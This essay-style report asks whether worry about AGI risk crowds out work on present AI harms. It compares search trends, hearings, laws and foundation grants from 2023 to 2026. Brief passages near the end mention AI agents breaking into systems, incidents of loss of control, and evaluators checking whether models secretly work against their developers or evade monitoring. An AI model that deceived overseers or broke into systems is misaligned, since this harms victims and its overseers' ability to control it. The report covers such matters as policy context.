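Late in 2023, Grunewald used Google searches and other evidence to compare interest in fourteen topics, organisations and people associated with present harms before and after warnings about existential risk became prominent that spring. Searches for most of them had risen. Interest in AI as a whole had also grown, so Grunewald tried to separate its influence from that of interest in existential risk with a simple statistical model. In the model, interest in existential risk slightly reduced searches for copyright and slightly increased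 searches for the Algorithmic Justice League. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

The model assumes that nothing else moved both kinds of search at once, which is unlikely. A new chatbot, for example, could send people to look up copyright and extinction on the same day. Copyright is also a much wider subject than AI, so the drop in copyright searches, the only clear loss, may be a coincidence. The search data make a large, sudden distraction in 2023 unlikely, but they provide no information about the three years since.

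### Lawmakers' time

Hours of hearings would be the most direct measure of lawmakers' time. In 2023 and 2024 the US Senate Judiciary Committee held six hearings on the oversight of AI, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony, according to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026). One was on the future of journalism, another was on election deepfakes, and the other four had general titles such as "Rules for Artificial Intelligence" and "Insiders' Perspectives". None of the titles mentions AGI, but witnesses at the general hearings may have spent much of their time on it. Finding out would require timing each subject in the recordings.

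The British summit of November 2023 is a better example for the critics. Of its four roundtables on risks, three dealt with subjects close to existential risk and one with democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said other international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle the wider harms. This division of work is reasonable if those bodies and governments do handle them.

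Speeches in parliament suggest that concerns other than AGI, such as copyright, take attention from some present harms. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) analysed what members of 33 parliaments said about AI and work. When they spoke of threats, 53.1% of the content was about lost jobs and insecure incomes. When they spoke of regulation, 36.1% was about copyright and the creative industries, and only 13.0% was about software that manages workers, human oversight and platform work. Musicians and publishers therefore received more of this attention than warehouse workers who object to surveillance software. The study covers only speeches about work, so it does not show how often the same members talked about AGI.

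The table compares the two kinds of risk using *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), which covers 684 American federal documents about AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including bills that never passed. It gives the number of documents that mention each risk and the number that also describe measures against it in some detail. One document can appear in several rows.

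| Risk | Mentioned | Described with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Loss or exposure of private information | 184 | 48 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |

The fifth row is closest to what people fear from AGI, and more than twice as many documents mention discrimination. Counting the third row with the fifth would put the two together well ahead of discrimination, but the third row, "dangerous capabilities," includes help for human hackers and weapon makers, so it mixes AGI risk with threats to national security. The clearest gap is between security and almost everything else. Federal officials wrote similarly little about job quality, the environment, and machines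 with goals of their own.

The counts have several weaknesses. They combine six years, so they cannot show a change after 2023. A minor bill counts as much as a major executive order. The counts also exclude general laws. American civil-rights law already forbids much of the discrimination that a biased program might cause, so legislators may have seen less need for an AI bill to address it. An AI model classified the documents for an MIT project, and MIT warns that the model tended to credit documents with covering risks that they barely covered.

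MIT's *AI Governance Map* is closer to the critics' view. It interprets the emphasis on model safety as a sign that legislators will give attention to it "rather than focusing on human centered risks". However, its example of a neglected risk is the welfare of AI systems, which is not what campaigners against biased software have in mind. It also acknowledges that legislators may not have reached the less common subjects yet.

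### Laws in five places

The laws that lawmakers pass are easier to check than how they spend their time, so the table compares laws on present harms with laws on the most capable models in the European Union and four American states. It covers the period through the end of 2025, plus a European delay in 2026.

| Place | Discrimination, employment and children | The most capable models |
|---|---|---|
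| European Union | AI Act of 2024: duties for AI used in areas such as hiring, credit and education, due in August 2026 but now put off to December 2027 | Same act: duties for powerful general-purpose models, in force since August 2025 |
| California | 2025: law on companion chatbots, with protections for children. The governor vetoed a bill on automated management and a stricter one on children's chatbots | 2024: governor vetoed SB 1047. 2025: he signed SB 53 |
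| New York | 2025: safeguards for users of companion chatbots | RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 after the governor won lower fines |
| Illinois | 2024: law against discriminatory AI in employment, in force since January 2026 | None |
| Colorado | 2024: broad law against discrimination by AI, put off from February to June 2026 | None |

Europe looks most like a case of distraction, but the European Commission's stated reasons for delaying some of its AI rules have nothing to do with AGI. The EU's duties for the most capable models started on time, while companies that sell hiring software got another 16 months to comply. AI inside regulated products got until August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission said that the technical standards companies needed were late and that the rules burdened business. The law that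 granted the delay also added bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material, both present harms.

Colorado delayed its AI discrimination law even though it had no frontier law to take up its legislators' attention. Businesses had complained about the cost, and legislators who met in August 2025 to amend the law could not agree on changes, so they postponed the date it would take effect. President Trump's executive order against state AI laws later singled out Colorado's. California debated both frontier AI and discrimination at length and passed laws on both.

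Bills on the most capable models and bills on present harms met the same resistance, which came from worry about cost, overreach and competition. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 partly because he feared it would burden California's AI companies. In New York, the governor's office negotiated the RAISE Act's largest fine down from $30 million to $3 million. When Newsom vetoed the bill on automated management in 2025, he called its requirements too broad, and he feared the stricter bill on chatbots could keep children from using them at all.

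If concern about AGI were crowding out laws on present harms, one would expect Illinois and Colorado to have done noticeably better at keeping theirs than California and New York, but only Illinois did. Five places are too few to prove anything, and officials do not always give their real reasons.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) breaks the distraction argument into premises, one of which is that talk of existential risk leads politicians to concentrate on future AI. The paper counters that Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in the same season he vetoed SB 1047, and that President Biden's 2023 executive order covered bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as more extreme dangers. It concludes that the argument is largely unsupported. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, so the paper is not neutral, but readers can check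 its examples.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, ending both the protections against bias and the duty to report safety tests. This also counts against a simple trade-off between concern about AGI and attention to present harms.

Government institutions can narrow their work in ways that a count of laws would miss. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It wanted the institute to concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, so some other present harms got more attention. It is hard to say how much concern about AGI contributed to this shift from bias to security.

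### Money

The easiest claim about money to test is that campaigners against present harms found it harder to raise funds after 2023. Swoboda and colleagues also cite Grunewald's comparison on this point. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 for five years in 2021 and $1.33 million for three years in August 2023. It gave Timnit Gebru's institute $1 million for three years in 2021 and $1.1 million for two years in August 2023. The annual value of the League's grants rose almost fourfold, and that of the institute's grants rose by about two-thirds.

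These are two of the most prominent organisations in the field, and their founders were often in the news that summer. A small tenants' group may have had a different experience. Foundations take months to approve a grant, so Ford may have decided on both grants before the extinction statement appeared. The much larger commitments that followed, including Humanity AI's in 2025, are stronger evidence that funding for work on present harms continued.

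Donors who pay for work on AGI would not necessarily otherwise have paid for work on present harms from AI. Coefficient Giving seems unlikely to have done so. Its staff compare unrelated causes, so if they lost interest in AGI they would probably move most of the money to others, such as malaria vaccines or farm animal welfare. Similarly, 80,000 Hours announced in 2025 that it would put its new effort into the transition to AGI. This shift took effort from other problems on its list, such as global health, more than from campaigns against biased software.

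This is an inference from how these organisations choose causes, because donors do not usually publish what they would have funded instead. It is weaker for technology donors who did not choose AI in this way, since some of them might have funded work on privacy or free speech if nobody had persuaded them to worry about extinction.

Concern about AGI may even have brought in some money for work on present harms. The British summit gave the ten foundations behind the 2023 pledge an audience and a reason to speak up, though they might have made the same grants anyway.

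Concern about present harms could also take attention from AGI risk. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he used concern about ordinary systems as a reason to reject a law on catastrophe, arguing that a bill about the largest models overlooked smaller, specialised ones that might prove just as dangerous. Omidyar Network's focus groups in 2023 had a similar effect on its first grants. But the network had never had a large programme on AGI, so work on extinction probably lost little money as a result.

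If AI's present harms disappeared, foundations with roots in civil rights would be unlikely to fund inspections under an AI treaty. Most would return to voting rights, schools or the arts. Work on present harms and work on AGI risk draw on largely separate money, which limits how much one can take from the other. They are more likely to compete for things they share, such as legislators' time, newspaper space and the few engineers who would consider working for a charity. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some research choices involve real trade-offs, because removing racist text from training data, for example, might do nothing to keep a system under control.

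## Which policy work each choice pays for

A funder's grant list best shows the effect of its choice of subject. These lists include groups that sue government agencies, train reporters, test AI models and place staff in legislatures.

### A ledger for 2024 to 2026

Funders may report the total they have pledged, the parts of it they have awarded to particular grantees, or the amounts they have paid those grantees, often over several years. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, shows how widely such amounts can differ. At the end of 2025 it held shares and rights to shares worth about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), but it gave away only about $41 million that year. By December 2026 it had approved another $1 billion in eight months and paid hundreds of millions of it, according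 to the Chinese technology site ITHome, citing the New York Times.

Humanity AI's ten members pledged $500 million over five years, an average of $100 million a year. The coalition's pooled fund announced its first awards on 12 May 2026. Ten organisations got $500,000 each, according to the Ford Foundation, and $3 million went to AI Civics, a project led by the research institute Data & Society. The fund also set aside $10 million for the open call, bringing its announced total to $18 million in about a year. Most of the pledge therefore has to come from the members' own budgets. The MacArthur Foundation has announced $10 million of its own grants to eight organisations as part of the initiative. Other members may have given much more, but the coalition does not seem to publish a running total.

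The European AI & Society Fund works on a much smaller scale. In January 2026 it renewed its support for 14 organisations for two years. Its *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations* gives the sizes of 13 grants, and its *Grantee Database* gives the other, €80,000 for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The grants total €1.83 million. The median is €120,000, or €60,000 a year, which would pay for about one member of staff.

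The largest sums are promises from people who work at Anthropic. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which would be about $37.8 billion at the company's February 2026 valuation, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Staff have also pledged shares "worth billions", which the company matches, according to NDTV. In October Anthropic said it would give 5% of the company to a new fund for the public good. The fund would have $100 billion if Anthropic reached the $2 trillion valuation some analysts expect, according to La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026).

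| Donor | Period | Amount | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity AI's members | Five years from October 2025 | $500 million | Pledged |
| Humanity AI's pooled fund | May 2026 | $8 million | Awarded |
| Humanity AI's open call | Autumn 2026 | $10 million | Set aside |
| MacArthur Foundation, grants aligned with Humanity AI | Since October 2025 | $10 million | Awarded |
| European AI & Society Fund, renewals | 2026 and 2027 | €1.83 million | Awarded |
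| Coefficient Giving, AI safety and security | 2024 | $168 million | Committed |
| The same | 2025 | $351 million | Committed |
| The same | 2026 | More than $1 billion | Expected |
| Future of Life Institute | 2025 | $26.7 million | Spent on grants |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, main round | 2026 | $14 million to $28 million | Expected |
| OpenAI Foundation, all programmes | 2025 | $41 million | Given |
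| The same | Eight months to December 2026 | $1 billion | Approved and partly paid |
| Anthropic's co-founders | No date | 80% of their wealth | Pledged |
| Anthropic's public-benefit fund | No date | 5% of the company | Promised |

Adding these rows together would give a misleading total, because some grants run for three years and others for one, and the OpenAI Foundation's billion includes medical research. Some money could also be counted twice, because one donor can give through another.

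The categories also differ. Coefficient Giving describes its totals as covering technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, meaning the training of people and the founding of organisations. It does not mention policy. The four recent grants that it singles out come to about $308 million:

- $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for research on alignment
- more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research
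- $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on the progress of AI
- $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute that would bring mathematicians into AI safety

Epoch's data are useful to policymakers, but the other three grants pay for science. So the expected billion isn't directly comparable to Humanity AI's money, much of which goes to advocacy.

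Comparing individual grants is rougher but fairer. One page of Open Philanthropy's grants database, from around February 2025, lists amounts for 24 grants, totaling $27.9 million. About half of that, $14.1 million, went to policy or governance, judging by the grants' titles and recipients. The largest of these grants was $5.4 million for the Oxford AI Governance Initiative. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that works on AI standards and on controlling access to computing power, got another $11.5 million over two years. That figure comes from *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* on Longterm Wiki, which copies the funder's grant notes.

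These policy grants total almost $26 million, while Humanity AI's first awards, MacArthur's grants and the European renewals total about $20 million. On this evidence, the two sides' policy budgets could be quite close, although their total budgets differ about tenfold. But both samples are incomplete, since Coefficient Giving has made hundreds of other grants and nine of Humanity AI's members have their own budgets. Even so, the think tank's grant alone was larger than Humanity AI's entire first round of pooled awards.

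### Lawsuits, reporting and organising

The European grants show most clearly how funding for work on present harms turns into policy. Civio, the Spanish group that won the BOSCO case in the Supreme Court, got €77,000 for three projects. Its journalists will investigate software that makes biased medical diagnoses or scores citizens as risks. Its lawyers will then use the ruling against agencies that cite security or intellectual property to keep their algorithms secret. Civio will also campaign for a national register of public algorithms.

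Other grantees work on how officials apply a law after it passes. The EU's AI Act leaves many details to technical standards, and companies can afford to send engineers to the committees that write them. ANEC, which represents consumers in standards work, got €118,800 partly to bring AI technologists into this process. Homo Digitalis, a Greek group, will build the country's first public registry of AI systems that national authorities and EU agencies use there, with a focus on borders and policing. Without the registry, a migrant may never learn that software was used in a decision about him.

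The fund also pays groups that speak for people AI systems might harm. The European Disability Forum will teach national organisations how to use the AI Act's complaints procedure. The European Sex Workers' Rights Alliance will train its members to protect their rights online. Foxglove, a legal campaign group, supports more than 900 Amazon workers in a case about union-busting and helps social media content moderators.

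Humanity AI's first grants fund similar work in the United States but include more journalism and public debate. Student Defense will write guidance for colleges that adopt AI, especially those with little money. AI Civics will bring people together in public libraries to discuss how AI should be used where they live. The Pulitzer Center, which trains journalists to report on AI, got $500,000 from the pooled fund and $1 million from MacArthur.

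Like the Pulitzer Center, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society appear on both lists. AI Now got $500,000 from the pool and $2 million from MacArthur. Data & Society got $500,000 from MacArthur and leads the $3 million library project. The three organisations receive or manage $7.5 million of the $18 million in the two sets of grants, about 42%. Humanity AI's open call, which prefers newcomers, may spread the money more widely.

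Success in this portfolio is often a ruling, a published investigation or a change in how an agency behaves. The work depends on someone already having a complaint, so it offers few ways to prevent a harm that no one has suffered yet.

### Tests, chips and trained people

Policy grants for catastrophic risk mostly pay for knowledge and people who can use it. The Open Philanthropy database lists a $240,597 grant to the Institute for Security and Technology for work on export controls for AI chips. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make, so a government that controls their sale can affect who builds such models. Software sales would be much harder to control because anyone can copy software.

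Several grants paid for ways to measure what models can do. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, got money for tests and a dashboard of AI's biological capabilities. The University of Illinois got $615,000 for research on zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A company could use one to prove to an auditor that it ran a safety test on a particular model while keeping the model's weights secret.

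Grants also pay for advocacy. Global Shield got $2.3 million to press governments to prepare for global catastrophes, and Good Ancestors Policy, an Australian group, got $580,000 for similar work. Training for Good got $461,069, partly for a fellowship that prepares people for careers in European technology policy. GovAI got $441,613 for fieldbuilding in addition to $3 million for its general costs.

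Fellowships in government have caused the most argument. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy had funded the salaries of AI fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trained them and placed them in the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and with the House and Senate committees most concerned with AI. Critics told Politico that this network was steering Washington's attention towards speculative catastrophes and promoting rules that could protect leading companies with ties to the funder. In December Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, which received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped shape President Biden's executive order on AI.

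Open Philanthropy replied that it had not taken an active part in choosing, training or placing Horizon's fellows, and Horizon denied that it had a policy agenda for them to carry out. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has used the same method since 1973, placing scientists in congressional offices, and few people see that as a takeover.

Politico showed who paid the fellows, and legislators and voters had good reason to know. It did not show that any fellow had changed a particular bill. Still, if a funder pays for applicants who already think catastrophe is the main problem, legislators will hear about catastrophe more often, even if the funder gives no orders and each fellow gives honest advice. A foundation focused on present harms could fund fellowships in the same way, and legislators would then hear more about present harms.

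Training and research can also serve purposes the funder did not intend. A person who learns to read a model's technical documents during a fellowship on bioweapons can later use that skill on welfare software.

### What American law allows a foundation to pay for

Both portfolios contain a lot of research and very little direct lobbying, partly because American law taxes private foundations on money they spend to influence legislation. The tax is 20% of the amount at first, and a foundation that does not correct the spending can owe another 100%. In practice, Ford or MacArthur cannot pay a group to persuade senators to vote for a bill.

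Foundations can pay for nearly all policy work other than lobbying. Lawsuits and comments on rules that government agencies are writing do not count as lobbying. A foundation may fund research that takes a position on a bill, provided the research sets out the facts fully and fairly and does not urge readers to contact their legislators. Experts may also advise a legislative committee that sends a written request for their help. This last exception favours people committees already know, such as think-tank researchers, over warehouse workers.

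A foundation can also support a charity that lobbies with its own money. The simplest way is a grant for general costs, with no part earmarked for lobbying. A grant for a particular project must not exceed the project's non-lobbying budget. If a civil-rights group plans to spend $200,000 of a $1 million campaign budget on lobbying, a foundation can give up to $800,000.

The charity has its own lobbying limit. Under the formula that most lobbying charities would choose, one that spends $2 million a year may use up to $250,000 of it for lobbying. Only a quarter of this, $62,500, can go to grassroots lobbying, which means asking members of the public to contact their legislators. Organising groups rely mainly on grassroots lobbying, so the law is a greater obstacle to the campaigns that Humanity AI's leadership rule favours than to a think tank that writes model bills.

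Charities cannot support candidates. Living donors and companies can, and they can also give without limit to organisations under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, which may lobby freely. According to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026), Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, which opposes restrictive AI rules, and Andreessen Horowitz and its founders gave it $50 million. The group is trying to influence at least 48 races for Congress. These donors' $75 million equals three-quarters of what Humanity AI's members pledged to spend in an average year.

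Money on the other side also includes non-foundation funding, such as Anthropic's $20 million for Public First Action. Anthropic employees had separately given $401,250 to the campaigns of four politicians who favour AI regulation, according to Transformer. Anthropic's new public-benefit fund will make no political donations, and the OpenAI Foundation may not make any, according to La Nación.

This gives people who worry about AGI an advantage that grant sizes don't reflect. Their donors are mostly alive and can spend their own money on lobbying and elections. Ford and MacArthur are endowed foundations whose founders died long ago. A donor who wants a law on biased hiring software therefore has fewer ways to pay for the last stage of the work, when legislators are about to vote. A few funders in the rights-and-democracy group have found a partial way round this, such as Open Society Foundations,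 which includes a 501(c)(4) organisation.

### Work that neither side pays for reliably

Neither portfolio clearly covers civil-society scrutiny of the companies that build the most capable models. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI agreed to give four outside groups access to its models and internal systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will look for models that could secretly work against their developers, and METR will examine alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest training run of one kind. Transluce will check OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study models during training.

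These evaluators can find out whether a model hides its behaviour, which no consumer group could do, but they don't represent workers, neighbours of data centres or the people whose systems the agents broke into. Somebody else would have to ask whether OpenAI told the victims soon enough or whether its managers broke a promise to the public. California's attorney general did so in November, when he sued OpenAI over what he called 80 incidents of loss of control. To bring a suit like this, a state government usually needs complaints and evidence from people outside government.

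Some public-interest groups already do this work. In 2025 a coalition of California nonprofits called EyesOnOpenAI asked the attorney general to examine OpenAI's change into a for-profit business. OpenAI later subpoenaed several of its critics and asked about their funding. One was Encode, a youth-led group that had campaigned for the state's frontier safety bills. A small group that gets such a subpoena needs lawyers and a donor who will keep paying for them when the company fights back.

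A few grants in the ledger support scrutiny of this kind. The Ada Lovelace Institute will work with the AI Office, the European body that supervises the most capable general-purpose models. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties got €200,000, the largest of the European renewals, to help regulators enforce the AI Act. It is well placed to do this because many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. MacArthur's $2 million for AI Now pays for work on national security and AI. MacArthur describes Humanity AI's security area as holding the people who build and deploy AI "to the highest standards", which could include frontier model developers.

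The donors who know most about these models often have ties to the companies that build them. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the OpenAI Foundation is finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience. He writes that one aim is to have a wider set of independent institutions evaluate models. Yet the foundation's wealth depends on the success of OpenAI, whose models those institutions might have to criticise.

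Grantees handle this problem differently. METR accepts no money from AI companies or their executives, according to Transformer, and has turned down other gifts to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety and two other groups had no published policy on gifts from AI company employees. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, and its publisher refuses donations from AI company employees.

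A foundation with no stake in an AI company could therefore pay an evaluator like METR, or a legal group that examines its findings, without the suspicion that follows the industry's money, including billions of dollars from Anthropic's founders. Ford's money came from cars and MacArthur's from insurance. Their endowments probably include technology shares, but neither fortune depends on one AI company. Nothing in either foundation's published statements rules out such grants.

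Campaigners who want AI development to stop also have trouble finding donors. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests, according to Transformer. She has an interest in that explanation, and funders turn down most applicants for many reasons. But Transformer also calls it reasonable to suspect that Anthropic's employees will give little to groups that want to stop their work, and foundations focused on present harms have no programme for a pause. Such groups therefore depend on a few donors, such as the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to AGI.

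### Grantees that cross the line

Some organisations and programmes already combine subjects from both portfolios. Humanity AI gave the Council on Foreign Relations $500,000 to analyse AI's consequences for the United States and the world, which can include national security. MacArthur gave New America $1 million for a series of international discussions on "shared AI challenges" and related work on geopolitics. Neither grant mentions AGI, but a researcher at either institution could study an AI treaty within the grant's subject.

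The OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme more openly combines work on speculative AGI risk with work on present harms. It covers four subjects: engineered pandemics, attacks on computer systems, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. In his plan for the programme, Zaremba discusses models that might deceive people or pursue their own goals, and he also promises independent research on how AI affects children's learning and relationships. He expects AI to approach and then pass human-level intelligence, so the foundation accepts the premise that critics call speculative. He still calls the four subjects "large, near-term risks".

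By contrast, the foundation's community fund gave $40.5 million to 208 local groups in December 2025 and a further $9.5 million later (OpenAI Foundation, *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, 2026). In October 2026 it announced $50 million for another 163 organisations (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). One of them, the New York group JustFix, is exploring AI tools that would help renters understand rent records and fight eviction. Mozilla's grant for Countering Tenant Screening also helped renters, but by funding the collection of evidence against the software that landlords use.

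This money is for present needs, and very little of it goes to policy. The rules in OpenAI Foundation's *Committing to communities* (2026) exclude think tanks, university centres and groups that spend more than $10 million a year. Applicants need a "genuine interest" in exploring AI, but they may use any company's products. A tenants' group that wanted to ban automated screening would find more support at Mozilla. The October grants were five times the size of Humanity AI's open call, so local charities are far more likely to receive money for using AI than for challenging it.

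### How applicants adapt

Applicants who know what each funder wants have a reason to describe the same work differently. Granted AI's *Humanity AI's First $18M* advises organisations to present their work under democracy, education, humanities, labour or security, and "not inside the technical-AI-safety frame". It says that technical safety has other donors with a different idea of how change happens. Granted AI is a business that helps people find and win grants, so it has a reason to know what works. But its advice does not show how many applicants followed it, or whether any changed their plans as well as their wording.

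Describing the same work differently to different funders can be harmless. A campaigner for incident reporting can honestly describe it to MacArthur as accountability and to Coefficient Giving as preparation for catastrophe, because it serves both aims. Problems arise when a grantee has to report what the money achieved. A group that took a grant for workers' rights would have to show results for workers, even if its staff cared more about rogue AI. After a few such grants, it would probably hire people who know about workplaces.

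Coefficient Giving's work with its grantees is direct evidence that a funder can change their plans. It encourages its strongest grantees to think about how they would spend more, and is "especially proud" of the cases in which its staff prompted them to bring bigger plans. Its examples are Redwood Research and Epoch AI, which is roughly tripling its capacity. The funder affected the size of the plans more than their subject, but an organisation that triples its staff with one donor's money will find it hard to disagree with that donor later.

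Algorithm Audit, a Dutch group that checks public algorithms, told the European AI & Society Fund that its grant had paid for more full-time staff and let it lead work on a Dutch technical standard. The fund assessed 24 grantees for renewal and dropped 10, without giving reasons for particular groups. Because the median grant is worth about one salary, a group that loses its grant may also lose the only person who knew the AI Act well.

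Nobody seems to have followed a set of applicants over several years to see which ones changed the subject of their work. Such a study would be fairly cheap. A researcher could compare the proposals a group sent to different funders with what it later published, though many groups would be reluctant to share proposals that failed. Without such a study, claims that foundations have steered civil society towards or away from AGI rest mostly on anecdotes.

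### Two research communities

Grants also affect whom researchers meet. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed and colleagues describe how people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk merged into one community around AI safety. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Longtermists give great weight to people who will live in the far future.

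The paper examines four places where this community makes and spreads its ideas: web forums and careers advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Each supports the others. A student might read about AI risk on a forum, follow career advice to work on it, win an essay prize and then join a research group whose papers forum members discuss. Members later take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, where they pass on the same assumptions. The grants in Open Philanthropy's database fit this description and include money for AI safety bootcamps, competition prizes and research training.

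According to the paper, outsiders need to understand this culture to judge its claims. That is reasonable, but the same could be said of the community around present harms, where a journalist might join the Pulitzer Center's network, cite an AI Now report and speak at a Data & Society event. Members of both communities tend to meet people who already agree with them about which problems matter. The paper describes how one community works but does not measure what its members would have believed without the grants.

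Roytburg and Miller found that most collaborations stay within AI safety or within AI ethics. This fits the picture here, but it does not show that donors caused the separation, because the study counted who wrote papers together and did not trace who funded them. Computer scientists who study alignment and sociologists who study discrimination use different methods, and they went to different conferences before most of this money arrived.

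A funder could test whether money is part of the cause by paying for joint projects and seeing whether the partners still work together after the grant ends. The University of Illinois research on audits would be a good place to start, since its techniques could help both a lawyer who suspects a hiring program of bias and an inspector who doubts a company's safety test. Neither of them can build the proof, and the engineers who can may not know which questions a court would ask.
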